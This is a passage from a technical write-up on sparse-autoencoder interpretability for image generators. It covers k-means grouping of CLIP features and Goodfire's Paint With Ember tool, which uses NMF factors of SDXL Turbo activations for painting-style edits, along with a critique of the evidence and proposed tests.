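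### Icons and edits

Groups have no names, so the interface shows what each one does with a generated icon. The program starts from the embedding of a neutral template image and reduces the template's features to a fifth of their strength so that they don't overpower the group's features. It then sets the group's features to a high constant value and uses Kandinsky 2.2 to generate an image from the result. Daujotas chose these numbers by trial and error. Values from 20 to 150 worked for Kandinsky 2.2, and other generators needed different ones.

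The user edits the picture by turning a whole group up or down. If $x$ is the embedding and the user multiplies the strengths in group $C$ by $s$, the new embedding is

$$x' = x + (s-1)\sum_{j\in C} f_j\, d_j$$

Setting $s = 0$ removes the group and $s = 2$ doubles it, with all its features keeping their relative strengths. Like the steering formula for SDXL Turbo, this one keeps the part of the embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Daujotas found in the June work that edits lost some of the image's aesthetic quality without this part, and added it back. This part would matter more for the August SAE, which misses 35% of the variance.

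In the June demonstration, which worked with single features, users could transfer the subject of one photograph to another, change the time of day or the number of subjects, and stack hundreds of edits. One commenter who tried it noticed that when features were pushed, the generator tended to quickly stop working well. Icons also use exaggerated strengths, so they show a group's effect more clearly than an ordinary edit would, but the effect may be somewhat different.

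### One group per feature

K-means is closely related to the NMF of the previous section. Bauckhage (2015), in *k-Means Clustering Is Matrix Factorization*, proves that its error is the error of a product of two tables:

$$\sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\lVert u_j-c_i\rVert^2=\lVert U-CZ\rVert^2$$

The columns of $U$ are the items to be clustered, here the feature directions, and the columns of $C$ are the centres. Each column of $Z$ contains a single 1, in the row of the group that the feature belongs to, and zeros elsewhere. For the three-group version of the cat photograph,

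$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Daujotas's version also weights each feature's error by its strength and keeps the cluster centres at length one. For two vectors of length one, $\lVert u-c\rVert^2 = 2-2\,u\cdot c$, so the centre $c$ with the smallest error is also at the smallest angle to $u$.

K-means puts a single 1 in each column, so it assigns each feature to only one concept, even when the feature belongs to two. For example, an image of a tabby on a striped cushion might have a "stripes" feature with strength 6. If k-means puts that feature in the cat's group, all six units go to the cat, and removing the cat also removes the cushion's stripes. NMF could instead assign four units to the cat and two to the cushion.

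Yet NMF couldn't recover that division from a CLIP embedding, because the table has only one row and so contains no differences between patches to learn from. A single factor identical to that row fits perfectly, and so does any division of it into non-negative parts. Relaxing the 1s and 0s in $Z$ gives soft clustering, a generalisation that *A Unified Matrix Factorization Framework for Classical and Robust Clustering* (2025) discusses. Soft clustering would let "stripes" belong partly to both groups, but it would set the shares by how similar the directions are, which doesn't indicate how striped the cushion is.

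Clustering by direction groups features that CLIP represents similarly, whether or not they belong to the same object. A feature for a dog's collar may be grouped with one for its owner's necklace instead of with features for the dog.

### How good the evidence is

Daujotas reports that many groups divide images into fairly natural parts and that steering with them works equally well in Stable Cascade. The evidence is a set of examples, a public demo and the author's judgement. Daujotas also chose the SAE by looking at samples of its features, and acknowledges that studying images chosen because they were interesting could miss unexpected behaviour. The case study doesn't compare the groups with random groups of equal activation mass, so it can't separate the benefit of clustering from the benefit of moving several features at once.

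The only quantitative results are for individual features from the June SAE. A reviewer judged that 88% of 200 random icons clearly showed the feature's effect. Gemini, Google's language model, labeled features from their top images and icons, and the reviewer rated 63% of a sample of 200 labels as good or great. The figures are encouraging, but the icons were made with features set to 7.5 times the highest strength found in the data. Human labels can also be wrong. Daujotas called the big cat in the August demo a tiger until a commenter pointed out that it was a leopard and that the edited versions were spotted or black.

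In a later study, *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results for CLIP features. They scored all 65,536 features of an SAE for interpretability and steerability. For interpretability, they measured how well a feature's activity matched a concept from a fixed list. For steerability, they gave LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, a blank white image, set the feature to a fixed value and asked for one word describing the image. The closer the word was to the feature's concept, the higher the score.

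Of the features, 38.7% were above average on interpretability, 43.9% on steerability, and 18.84% on both. If the two properties were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 17.0%, so a feature's interpretability only weakly predicts its steerability. This result may not carry over fully to the case study, since Kulkarni and colleagues used a different CLIP encoder, read one of its inner layers, and scored words instead of pictures. Still, k-means groups every active feature, and some members of a group may contribute little when the user turns the group up.

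Grouping also can't easily add concepts that are missing from the dictionary. Kulkarni and colleagues found 96.3% of a standard set of 1,197 visual concepts in their SAE's dictionary, but only 55.3% and 72.8% of two larger sets related to ImageNet, even though they had trained the SAE on ImageNet images. Several features might together represent a missing concept, but someone would have to find the right combination.

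### Comparison with adversarial networks

One commenter asked how the SAE's features compare with the latent space of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN's generator turns a vector of random numbers, usually called $z$, into an image in a single pass. It is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. Daujotas hadn't worked with GANs, so the commenter suggested an answer.

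In the commenter's view, $z$ is the better tool for precise editing. Its values follow a simple, known distribution, so users can sample around an image or move smoothly between two images. They can also find the $z$ that reproduces an existing image exactly, attach sliders to its variables and redraw the image with little computation after each change. Diffusion models with SAEs offered only clumsy, computationally intensive equivalents.

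Finding useful directions in a GAN is harder than this suggests. Ramesh and colleagues write that it takes "luck and diligent manual examination", and count text-based editing as an advantage of CLIP. They also reconstruct existing images accurately by storing the decoder's starting noise alongside the embedding. The speed advantage the commenter describes is real compared with a decoder that needs many steps, but smaller compared with one-step diffusion models such as SDXL Turbo.

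The commenter thought $z$ was poorly suited to representing rare yes-or-no properties. A typical $z$ has 64 to 512 variables, too few to reserve one for each rare property, so the GAN has to encode these properties in complicated combinations of variables. A smooth variable also has middle values, at which the model may draw a face with half a pair of glasses. An SAE has tens of thousands of features and leaves most of them at exactly zero, which suits rare properties much better. The commenter suggested combining the two by training an SAE on the $z$ vectors of a large set of images, but offered no experiment.

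### One vector for the whole picture

A CLIP embedding has no patches, so a user can't confine an edit to one region with a mask. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* describes a feature for golden retrievers and another for there being two of something. Given a photograph of two retrievers, a user who turned down the "two" feature might get a picture with one dog, but couldn't choose which dog stays or where it stands. Those details depend on how the decoder redraws the entire image from the new embedding and its starting noise.

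Daujotas says that using a single pooled embedding is a limitation, and proposes studying the richer text representations that guide newer generators such as SDXL and SDXL Turbo. Goodfire instead put its SAE inside SDXL Turbo's image network.

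## Paint With Ember: computing the factors of one image

An SAE inside SDXL Turbo gives each image patch its own list of feature strengths, so NMF can use differences between patches, which a CLIP embedding doesn't provide. Paint With Ember generates an image, reads the activations of block down.2.1 in all 256 patches and runs the SAE on each. NMF then splits the table of feature strengths into a handful of factors, and a language model that accepts images labels each factor. Goodfire trained the SAE once, but the program repeats the factorisation for every new image.

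### The table that NMF receives

The SAE is a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 10$ and a dictionary eight times as long as the activation, which gives 10,240 features, twice as many as Surkov and colleagues used for the same block. The table for one image has 256 × 10,240 entries, about 2.6 million, and only around 2,560 of them (0.1%) are above zero. If 300 different features are active in the image, the other 9,940 columns are all zeros, and the best-fitting factors have zeros there too. In practice, NMF only has to summarise a few hundred columns.

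Goodfire tried values of $k$ from 10 to 48 and dictionaries from 4 to 16 times the length of the activation. It reports that the combination it chose, with $k = 10$, gave the best quantitative and qualitative results, but doesn't publish the figures. Reconstruction was almost certainly not the only criterion, since Surkov and colleagues raised the captured variance at down.2.1 from 73.7% to 78.8% by doubling $k$ from 10 to 20. They used $k = 160$ in later experiments. Goodfire presumably accepted worse reconstruction to get shorter, more readable lists of features. Ten was the lowest value it tried, so a smaller one might have suited its purpose better.

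### What the features cover

Goodfire made an icon for each feature by steering SDXL Turbo towards the feature's decoder direction as it generated a picture in one step from an empty prompt. The technique comes from Surkov and colleagues, according to their project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet then labelled each feature from three such pictures with different starting noise. These labels describe what a feature produces by itself, which may differ from what activates it in ordinary images.

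Most features represent physical things, with clusters for architecture, hats, facial features and vehicles. Some are surprisingly specific, such as those for Munch's *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo, the Oval Office and Buzz Lightyear. Goodfire had expected only general features in such an early layer, and it did observe this for people named in the prompt. For them, down.2.1 uses general human-face features, and later cross-attention layers turn the face into a particular person. Goodfire attributes the more specific features to their subjects being distinctive, or common in the training data of SDXL Turbo or of the SAE. If the SAE's training data are the reason, a feature for the Oval Office is weak evidence that the generator itself treats the Oval Office as special.

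Other features correspond to actions, such as opening one's mouth (feature 7446) or putting one's hands on one's face in distress (4045), and to interactions, such as hugging (4071) or squaring up to fight (9820). When Goodfire added the fighting feature to a region between two animals, the animals turned to face each other and bared their teeth. With the distress feature, monkeys touched their faces with their paws, and Minecraft figures used their block-shaped arms. Goodfire concludes that SDXL Turbo has learned to apply an action to different subjects. The examples support this, though there are only a few of them, and much of the adaptation to each subject may happen in layers after down.2.1.

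Action features can mix separate concepts in one factor. NMF groups features that are active in the same patches, so a galloping feature would normally end up in the same factor as the horse's coat, and copying the horse would also copy the gallop. A hugging feature that covers two people could put both in one factor.

### Three to eight factors

Goodfire found that three to eight factors usually split an image into the most intuitive elements to paint with. This is a judgement by eye, and a picture with a dozen separate things will need more factors or some merging. The article's labelled example has three factors, which the language model called "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field". The factorisation describes each patch with only three numbers, one for each factor.

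A factor keeps the same mixture of features wherever it is active, which is a problem for objects with distinct parts. Suppose one patch contains a horse's head and another its hindquarters, and that the strengths of muzzle, coat and tail are:

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&0\\0&2&3\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&4&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&2&1.5\\1.5&2&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

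This is the best fit with one factor. It loses 35% of the table's squared size, and each end of the horse now has both a weak muzzle and a weak tail. Later layers may still distinguish the two ends. A second factor would make the fit exact but would split the horse between two factors. Using more factors therefore keeps more of an object's internal layout but makes the object less likely to stay a single unit.

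In this example, the muzzle and tail features share no patch, so only the coat feature, which is active in both patches, links them in the table. Real SAEs can produce similar gaps between features of one concept. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) calls it "shattering" when the activations of one concept vary along a curve or surface and different features each cover a small region of it. NMF can group these features only if they occur together somewhere in the image or if other features connect them.

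Goodfire describes factors as clusters of features based on co-occurrence and spatial layout, though the layout matters only through which patches the features share. The SAE also processes each patch separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) attributes features with scattered active patches to this separate processing, and proposes an SAE that doesn't treat patches as independent. On the activations of DINOv2, an image-analysis network, the new SAE's features were more region-shaped and matched concepts better, but it reconstructed the activations somewhat less accurately. If the features of Goodfire's SAE are similarly scattered, a factor may fill some of the gaps, because it can be active in a patch that contains only some of its features. Nobody has measured how often that happens in SDXL Turbo.

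A single feature dominates many of the factors, while others are more even blends. Goodfire gives no counts, but they would be easy to produce. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of a factor's total weight, the effective number of features in the factor is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Ten features with equal shares give 10, whereas one feature with 90% and two with 5% each give about 1.5. A lawn factor with a value of 1.5 would hardly differ from the grass feature alone. It would still save the user from searching through 10,240 features, but it would not be a higher-level concept in any interesting sense.

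### Why position features produce stripes

Some features mark locations in the image instead of its contents. Feature 770 is active only in the four corners, and feature 6214 only along the top border. SDXL Turbo has no positional encoding for patches, the usual way to give a network each patch's location, but its activations contain that information anyway. Surkov and colleagues trained linear probes (classifiers that use weighted sums of an activation's numbers) to identify a patch's row and column from the activation that enters down.2.1. The probes were 97.9% accurate on images outside the training set. As Goodfire acknowledges, labels and icons for position features are often uninterpretable or misleading, because a picture can't easily show the abstract idea of a border.

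If position features stay in the table, NMF often produces factors that form stripes along the edges of the image. A top-border feature is active whether the border contains sky, trees or a roof, so its map doesn't match any object's map. It may still get a factor if it is strong, because NMF minimizes squared error. For example, a feature with strength 5 in all 16 patches of the top row has a squared size of 16 × 25 = 400. A small object elsewhere that covers 30 patches with three features at strength 2 has a squared size of 30 × 3 × 4 = 360. If only one factor is left, using it for the stripe reduces the error more than using it for the object. With only three to eight factors in total, one or two stripes take up a large share of them.

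Goodfire therefore removes the position features before fitting NMF, which finds both the mixtures $H$ and the strengths $W$. It then puts the features back and transforms the image's complete table with the fitted model, which keeps $H$ fixed and recomputes only $W$. Goodfire reports that this procedure didn't noticeably affect the output image.

It's not obvious what including the features in the second step achieves. During fitting, the columns of the position features contain only zeros, so the best-fitting $H$ has zeros there as well. If $P$ is the set of position features, and $V_i$ and $H_i$ are the columns for feature $i$, the squared error in the second step is

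$$\lVert V-WH\rVert^2=\sum_{i\notin P}\lVert V_i-WH_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i\in P}\lVert V_i\rVert^2$$

The second sum doesn't depend on $W$, so with the standard squared-error objective, restoring the position features leaves the factor strengths unchanged. The product $WH$ still contains no position features, so they would reach the image only if the program added them back separately. Goodfire doesn't describe the step in enough detail to tell whether the program does this. The generator may not need the position features, since the probes found position in the activations before down.2.1 had added its update.

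### Shared features, separate factors

Goodfire calls features global properties of the model. Factors belong to a single image, so the second factor of one image has no connection with the second factor of another.

A factor's mixture is still a list of weights over the shared dictionary, so the program can copy it into another image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* objects to reusing neuron groups that are meant to explain a particular photograph. Painting is less demanding, because a copied horse factor only has to produce a recognisable horse, even if it also brings in the evening light or the grass around the hooves from the original image.

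Using an old factor to find the same kind of thing in a new picture is harder. Suppose a golden retriever's factor has weights of 2, 1 and 1 for golden fur, ear and muzzle, and a patch of a poodle in another picture has strengths of 2, 1 and 1 for curly fur, ear and muzzle. The retriever factor fits the patch best at a strength of 0.33, where it accounts for only 11% of the patch's squared size, even though the two dogs share two of their three features.

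Factorising many images together would produce shared factors. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) applies NMF to the activations of image networks, within single pictures and across sets of them, and can match heads with heads and torsos with torsos. For Paint With Ember, a table for 1,000 images would have 256,000 rows. Covering everything in those images would take far more than eight factors, and the shared factors would probably fit each image less well than its own factors do.

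Factors computed from a single image are limited evidence of what the generator represents. The "galloping horse" factor shows that certain features were active together in one picture, in roughly fixed proportions. SDXL Turbo may have no unit for galloping horses, since separate representations of a horse, a gallop and a certain light could produce the same factor if they coincided in that picture. The evidence for such a unit would be stronger if similar factors recurred in many independently generated images.

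Even SAE features are only partly a property of the model. Researchers train the SAE after the generator is finished, and the two SAEs for down.2.1 divide the same block into 5,120 and 10,240 features. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025), an earlier version of Shafran and colleagues' work on semi-NMF, criticizes SAE training for not being explicitly tied to the model's computations.

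### The cat's head

Goodfire uses two pictures to support blending features. Painting with a "cat head" factor produced a cat's head, while painting with only that factor's highest-weighted feature produced a different creature. Picking the strongest feature in a region would therefore have been a poor shortcut here. Goodfire also takes the result as a sign that factors can capture important interactions between many features, but this is harder to establish from two pictures.

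Dropping the other features also makes the edit weaker, so the strange creature could be the result of a weak edit and not of missing eyes or fur. For example, if a blend consists of nine features with perpendicular directions of length one and weights of 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the whole blend has length 7, while the top feature alone has length 4. When Surkov and colleagues generate an image from a single feature, they multiply its average strength by $k$ to make up for a similar loss from turning off the other features. Goodfire doesn't say whether it rescaled the top feature.

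The starting noise could also affect the result. Goodfire used three seeds to label each feature but shows only one pair of pictures for the cat. With several seeds, one could count how often each version gives a recognisable cat's head. If the features were added one by one, in order of weight, and a cat appeared after the first three, the factor's remaining, lower-weighted features would be unnecessary.

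None of this would show that the proportions found by NMF matter. To test that, one could keep the cat features and shuffle their weights, or use random blends of other active features scaled to the same length. If shuffled weights produced equally good cats, the choice of features would matter but not their exact proportions. Showing that the features interact would also require painting with the blend minus its top feature and checking whether the parts have effects together that they don't have separately.

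A more demanding test would compare NMF with averaging the feature strengths over the patches of the original cat's head, which requires no factorisation. NMF should have an advantage where the head overlaps other things, because it can assign their features to other factors. If the two methods produced similar cats, NMF would still be useful for finding the region automatically, but its blend of features would offer little advantage over the average. Goodfire is also interested in other ways of grouping features and in nested SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together.

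### Measuring the factors

The article contains no quantitative evaluation of the factors. Others could do one, since NMF is a standard procedure and Goodfire has published the SAE on Hugging Face (last updated 27 May 2025).

The easiest quantity to compute is the share of the table that the factors reproduce, $1-\lVert V-WH\rVert^2/\lVert V\rVert^2$, for each number of factors from three to eight. The images should be compared too, because a small error in the table can still remove an eye from the picture. One could run the rest of SDXL Turbo once with the SAE's full reconstruction and once with the factors' approximation, then measure how much the pixels differ. A good score wouldn't prove that the factors are meaningful. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* notes that an SAE can reconstruct accurately however it organises a concept. The same applies to factorisation, as the SVD's perfect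 fit to the dog and flower table showed.

To test whether the factors are stable, one would fit the same table from perhaps 20 random starting points, pair up the factors from different runs and calculate the cosine similarity of each pair's mixtures. A value of 1 means that two factors have identical proportions. A fixed starting point would hide any variation between runs without making the factors more meaningful. It would also help to check whether the horse factor in a three-factor fit still appears when the fit uses four or five factors.

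To test whether factors follow objects, one can turn their maps into outlines. *Segmentation by Factorization* (2024), which applies NMF to the network activations of medical tissue images, assigns each location to its strongest factor:

$$\beta_p=\arg\max_k W_{pk}$$

The mixtures must be scaled to the same length before this comparison makes sense, because the scale of a factor is arbitrary. The outline can then be compared with one from a segmentation program, such as Grounded SAM2, which Surkov and colleagues used to locate objects named in words. If the program's horse covers 40 patches, the factor's horse covers 50, and they share 35, the overlap is 35 of the 55 patches covered by either, or 64%. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* reports segmentation results on a par with the leading methods of its time, so NMF can find object outlines in some networks. On SDXL Turbo's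 grid of 16 × 16 patches, even a perfect factor would have a coarse outline.

Labels need a separate test, because a language model can write a plausible phrase for a vague factor. People or a second model could look at a factor's map and choose its label from a list that also includes things visible elsewhere in the picture. In three online studies with 481 participants, Serre, Oliver and colleagues (2024) compared explanations based on single neurons with explanations from dictionary methods, a family that includes SAEs and NMF. A similar study could compare single features with factors. If people recognised both equally well, factors would give users fewer things to handle but would be no easier to understand than single features.

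## Paint With Ember: generating and editing with factors

Once NMF has split an image into factors, Paint With Ember lets the user edit the two tables that describe them. The first table, $W$, contains the strength of each factor in each patch. With five factors and a 16 × 16 grid of patches, it has 1,280 entries. The second, $H$, contains each factor's mixture of features. Each of the factor edits Goodfire describes changes one of these tables. The program then converts the tables back into activations, and SDXL Turbo generates a new image from them.

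### Edits to the two tables

Painting, dragging and erasing change $W$, which holds where each factor is. Adjusting a factor's content changes $H$, which holds what each factor consists of. In the four-patch example, the dog's mixture in $H$ is two units of fur, one of ear and one of muzzle, and the flower's is three units of petal and one of leaf. The dog's strengths in $W$ are 2, 1, 0 and 1 across the four patches, and the flower's are 0, 0, 1 and 1.

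| Edit | Change to the tables | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | set entries of $W$ | flower at 1 in patch 2: (2,1,1,3,1) |
| Drag | move entries of $W$ to other patches | dog from patch 1 to patch 3: see below |
| Erase | set entries of $W$ to zero | no dog in patch 4: (0,0,0,3,1) |
| Scale | multiply a column of $W$ | flower doubled: (0,0,0,6,2) in patch 3 and (2,1,1,6,2) in patch 4 |
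| Adjust content | change a row of $H$ | fur weight from 2 to 4: (8,2,2,0,0) in patch 1, with extra fur in patches 2 and 4 too |

Doubling a column of $W$ has the same effect as doubling the matching row of $H$, but only $W$ lets the user limit the change to part of the picture. A content edit reaches every patch where the factor is active. This matters for the two golden retrievers that share a factor. To give longer fur to the left one alone, a program would first have to split the factor's map $w$ into a left and a right part:

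$$w\,h = w_{\text{left}}\,h + w_{\text{right}}\,h$$

The picture stays the same, but each dog now has its own copy of the mixture $h$, and the user can edit one copy without changing the other.

The rows of $H$ can come from different images, so a program can paint with a pyramid factor from one picture and a wave factor from another. Strad, who wrote about the app on the Effective Altruism Forum while it was open, made a picture from an ocean wave, tall grass, a pyramid and skyscraper façades. NMF leaves the scale of each factor arbitrary, so combining factors this way requires a common convention for scaling them. Without one, a strength of 1 might produce a faint wave and an overpowering pyramid.

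Users can also paint with a single feature. This adds a row to $H$ with one non-zero weight and a column to $W$ for the painted patches.

### From the tables to a new picture

To get back to the generator, the program multiplies the edited tables $W'$ and $H'$, which gives a strength for every feature in every patch. The SAE's decoder turns these strengths into an activation:

$$x'_p = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i (W'H')_{pi}\, d_i = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_k W'_{pk}\, g'_k, \qquad g'_k=\sum_i H'_{ki}\,d_i$$

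The program injects the result at down.2.1 while SDXL Turbo is running, and the remaining layers finish the picture. In the second form of the equation, each factor amounts to one direction $g'_k$ in activation space, which the program could compute once and reuse for every brushstroke. With five factors, filling all 256 patches would then take about 1.6 million multiplications, which is negligible next to a run of SDXL Turbo with its 3.5 billion parameters.

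It also means that with five factors, every patch is a mixture of five directions in a space of 1,280 dimensions. Whatever the factors and the SAE fail to capture is missing. Goodfire's article doesn't explain what the program does about this, and there are two plausible designs. The first uses $x'_p$ as it stands. The second keeps the original activation $x_p$ and adds only the change:

$$x'_p = x_p + \sum_k \big(W'_{pk}\, g'_k - W_{pk}\, g_k\big)$$

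Adding only the change avoids the SAE's reconstruction error, as it does when steering with a single feature. The first design includes that error, so it alters the picture before the user paints anything.

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the second design, applied to a language model. The program changes some feature strengths, decodes them, and adds back the SAE's error, so the edit preserves everything the SAE missed.

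Paint With Ember probably uses the first design, at least for scenes that users paint on a blank canvas, because there is no original activation to keep. Goodfire also writes that without a prompt, the injected activations from the canvas are the only input guiding the model. Either design would work for scenes that the app generates and the user then edits.

Keeping the error would cause another problem when objects move. Suppose the SAE rebuilds the dog in patch 1 with an error $e_1$, so the activation there is $b_{\text{pre}} + 2g_{\text{dog}} + e_1$. Dragging the dog away leaves $b_{\text{pre}} + e_1$. Part of $e_1$ is information about the dog that the SAE failed to capture, and it stays in a patch that should no longer contain a dog. The error could be large, since Surkov and colleagues' SAE with $k = 10$ missed 26% of the variance at this block. The problem doesn't arise in a chatbot,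 where nothing moves from place to place.

Goodfire's article also doesn't specify whether the SAE covers the block's full output or, like the SAEs of Surkov and colleagues, only the block's update. If it covers only the update, the edit doesn't change what earlier layers have already computed, and that still reaches the later layers.

### Moving the dog onto the flower

Dragging the dog from patch 1 to patch 3, where the flower is, changes the tables as follows:

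$$W'H=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\\2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\2&1&1&0&0\\4&2&2&3&1\\2&1&1&3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Patch 3 now contains both the dog and the flower at full strength. Its row is the sum of the two, and a sum doesn't record order, so (4,2,2,3,1) could equally describe a dog in front of a flower or a flower in front of a dog. Unless some feature represents depth, the later layers have to determine which one hides the other. They could also blend the two into something with petals and fur.

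The overlap is also stronger than anything in the original image, and excessive strengths commonly spoil a picture. If the feature directions are perpendicular and of length one, the new patch 3 has length 5.8, while the longest original patch has length 4.9. In patch 4, where dog and flower overlapped naturally, each had a strength of only 1. The user could imitate that by lowering the moved dog's strength to 1, which gives (2,1,1,3,1), or erase the flower first, which gives (4,2,2,0,0).

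Patch 1 has the opposite problem. Its row is all zeros, which the decoder turns into $b_{\text{pre}}$, the same vector for every empty patch in every image. The table never had any data on the lawn behind the dog because the dog hid it, so the program cannot uncover it. The later layers must generate the missing piece from the prompt, the starting noise and the neighbouring patches, which influence it through self-attention, or the user can paint grass there.

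Neighbouring patches can also cause the network to undo an edit. In the example, patch 2 still contains dog at strength 1, and a network that has learned what dogs look like might extend the dog back into patch 1. In its work on Llama, Goodfire found that turning one feature up usually worked, but preventing a behaviour often required pushing several features below zero. Goodfire suggests that the network may restore what a single edit removes. Erasing a whole factor removes many features at once, which should make them harder to restore, though nobody has tested this in Paint With Ember.

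### The demonstrations

In one of Goodfire's demonstrations, the user opens a boat factor, lowers the weight of "sailboat" and raises that of "ship with large sails", and the boat changes accordingly. This edit changes only $H$ and leaves the boat's map in $W$ as it was, so a larger ship has to fit into the same patches unless the user also paints a larger area.

In the conference talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Bissell (2025), one of the tool's developers, gives a longer demonstration. He painted a pyramid into a corner, added a wave and dragged the pyramid around the picture. He then erased the pyramid and painted a lion's face in its place. He opened the lion factor to show its features, the strongest of which was a lion face. As he turned that feature down and a more rat-like one up, the picture changed smoothly from one animal to the other. Some of the intermediate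 pictures looked odd, perhaps because SDXL Turbo has rarely or never had to generate such mixtures.

Bissell also removed the lion's mane and adjusted other features, which made the face look more like a tiger's. He suggested that the model represents a tiger roughly as a lion without its mane. This is weak evidence, because he changed several features at once. One could remove only the mane, then generate ordinary tigers and check whether they activate the remaining lion features. If they mostly activate separate tiger features, the model doesn't normally draw tigers the way the edit did.

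Edits to actions use single features. Goodfire painted "animal opening its mouth" onto a dragon, and the dragon opened its mouth. Bissell did the same with a lion at different strengths. At low strength the lion opened its mouth a little, and at high strength it roared. The feature needs an animal nearby to work as an action, because painting it alone produces a disembodied open mouth.

An edit can change the image well beyond the painted area. When Goodfire painted the "fighting" feature only into the gap between two animals, both turned and bared their teeth. A user who wants to keep the rest of the scene fixed therefore can't rely on the edges of a brushstroke to contain the edit. Painting the "hugging" feature into the same gap between the same animals would test whether the effect depends on the feature's meaning. If the animals bared their teeth again instead of embracing, almost any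 strong edit in that spot might cause this reaction.

The distress gesture shows how the tool differs from copying and pasting pixels, since monkeys make the gesture with paws and Minecraft figures make it with blocks. The generator does most of the drawing in this kind of edit, which is convenient when the result is what the user wanted, but the user has few ways to correct it otherwise.

All of these are selected examples. Neither Goodfire nor Bissell reports how often an edit fails, or how many attempts a demonstration took.

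### Prompts, style and faces

The canvas enters SDXL Turbo at one block, down.2.1, but the prompt enters at every transformer block through cross-attention. If a user paints a dog and types "a cat on a sofa", the injected activations represent a dog, while the blocks after down.2.1 still receive information about a cat from the prompt. The result depends on which influence is stronger in each layer, and could be a dog with a cat's face.

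In earlier versions of the app, Goodfire let users combine the canvas with open-ended prompts. It found that the two interacted in unintuitive ways, especially when they conflicted, and that users enjoyed the tool more when the prompt controlled only style. The public version limits prompts to style, and the canvas can supply the content alone. Goodfire reports that generation works well with no prompt, and *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* gives similar evidence for single features. With an empty prompt and only one feature active, the down.2.1 block produced meaningful images, while up.0.1, a later block, produced images that looked like textures.

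This difference between the blocks also explains why style was hard to add to the canvas. Goodfire expects that SAEs on later layers could replace the style prompt, and up.0.1 would be an obvious candidate because it mainly affects colour and texture. But the blocks don't fully separate style from content. In slides on their work, Surkov and colleagues list both adding objects and changing the style as effects of down.2.1. A tree factor taken from a watercolour may therefore carry over some of the watercolour style, even if the style prompt specifies a photograph.

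Specific people are even harder to reproduce. Since down.2.1 represents a named person with general face features, a face factor copied from a picture of a celebrity would presumably produce somebody else. The later cross-attention layers that complete the likeness need the person's name in the prompt, but the public app reserved the prompt for style. Allowing names there wouldn't fully solve this, because with two faces on the canvas and one name in the prompt, nothing in $W$ or $H$ specifies which face the later layers should apply the name to.

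In the Llama work, Goodfire noticed that some features were easy to steer with while very similar ones had little or no effect. Goodfire conjectures that a network can spread one feature over several layers. When this happens, an SAE at a single layer captures only part of the feature, and later layers compute the rest regardless of the edit. Faces at down.2.1 seem to be a clear example, and other concepts may be affected in less obvious ways.

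### What a 16 × 16 grid cannot express

The finished image contains much finer detail than a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, but the later layers add that detail and the user can't control where it goes. A bird 20 pixels wide fits inside one patch, and the user can't choose whether it sits on the left or right side. To draw a ship's rope or a thin branch, the user would have to paint a row of whole patches, each containing a short piece of it.

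Objects can only move in steps of 32 pixels. If a program tried to move a dog by half a patch by splitting its strength between two neighbouring patches, changing (2, 0) to (1, 1), the table would have the same values as for a fainter dog that covers both patches.

Resizing has a related difficulty. A program can double a cat's head from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 patches by copying each patch's features into four new patches. But if the old patch contained an eye and a cheek, all four new patches get that same mixture of features, even where they should contain only part of an eye. Goodfire's SAE has separate features for close-ups of cat faces, so a properly enlarged head may need different features as well as more patches.

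Rotation fails for the same reason. The program can turn the outline of a standing dog by 90 degrees, but $H$ doesn't change. If the mixture contains features for an upright dog, every patch still gets those features, so the generator may draw a standing dog squeezed into a tall, narrow region.

$W$ also doesn't record how many objects there are. Two dogs with a gap between them form two regions. If the user drags them together, they become one wide region, and $W$ is the same as it would be for one long dog. The later layers then determine how many dogs appear, and the user can't specify two unless the SAE happens to have a feature for pairs.

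A finer grid would help with position and thin shapes, but not with counting or depth. Counting and depth would need a table of objects, with an entry for each dog and a rule for which one is in front.

### Availability

Goodfire published its article about the tool on 27 May 2025 and still listed it among its research in June 2026, but the app has closed. The organisers of the AI Engineer World's Fair, where Bissell spoke, note in their written version of the talk that the interactive demo is no longer running. In February 2026, Goodfire announced on its page about steering Llama 3 that it had deprecated its "SAE demo interface and API", without mentioning Paint With Ember.

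The app is no longer available, but Goodfire still lists the SAE on Hugging Face. SDXL Turbo is also public, so a programmer could build a similar editor. They would have to make several choices that the article doesn't specify, including what to inject in empty patches, how to put factors from different images on one scale, and whether to keep the part of the activation that the SAE misses.

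## Testing what features mean in SDXL Turbo, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 1.4

Each factor in Paint With Ember is a weighted list of SAE features, so its label can mislead if the features don't mean what they seem to. Someone who sees a feature labeled "hat" will probably assume that hats activate it, that nothing else does, and that adding it to a picture adds a hat, but none of these follows from the others.

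Researchers distinguish a feature's sensitivity (it is active wherever the concept occurs), specificity (it is active only there) and causality (changing it changes the picture as the label predicts). Suppose 300 out of 10,000 pictures contain a hat, and a feature is active in 100 pictures, 90 of them with hats. Its activity is good evidence of a hat, but it misses 210 of the 300 pictures with hats. Someone who labels the feature from the ten pictures where it is most active would probably see a hat in every one, and wouldn't learn how often it is active without a hat or how many hats it misses. Even a feature that detected every hat and nothing else might not affect the picture, if later layers draw hats from other information.

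### Captions for the features of SDXL Turbo

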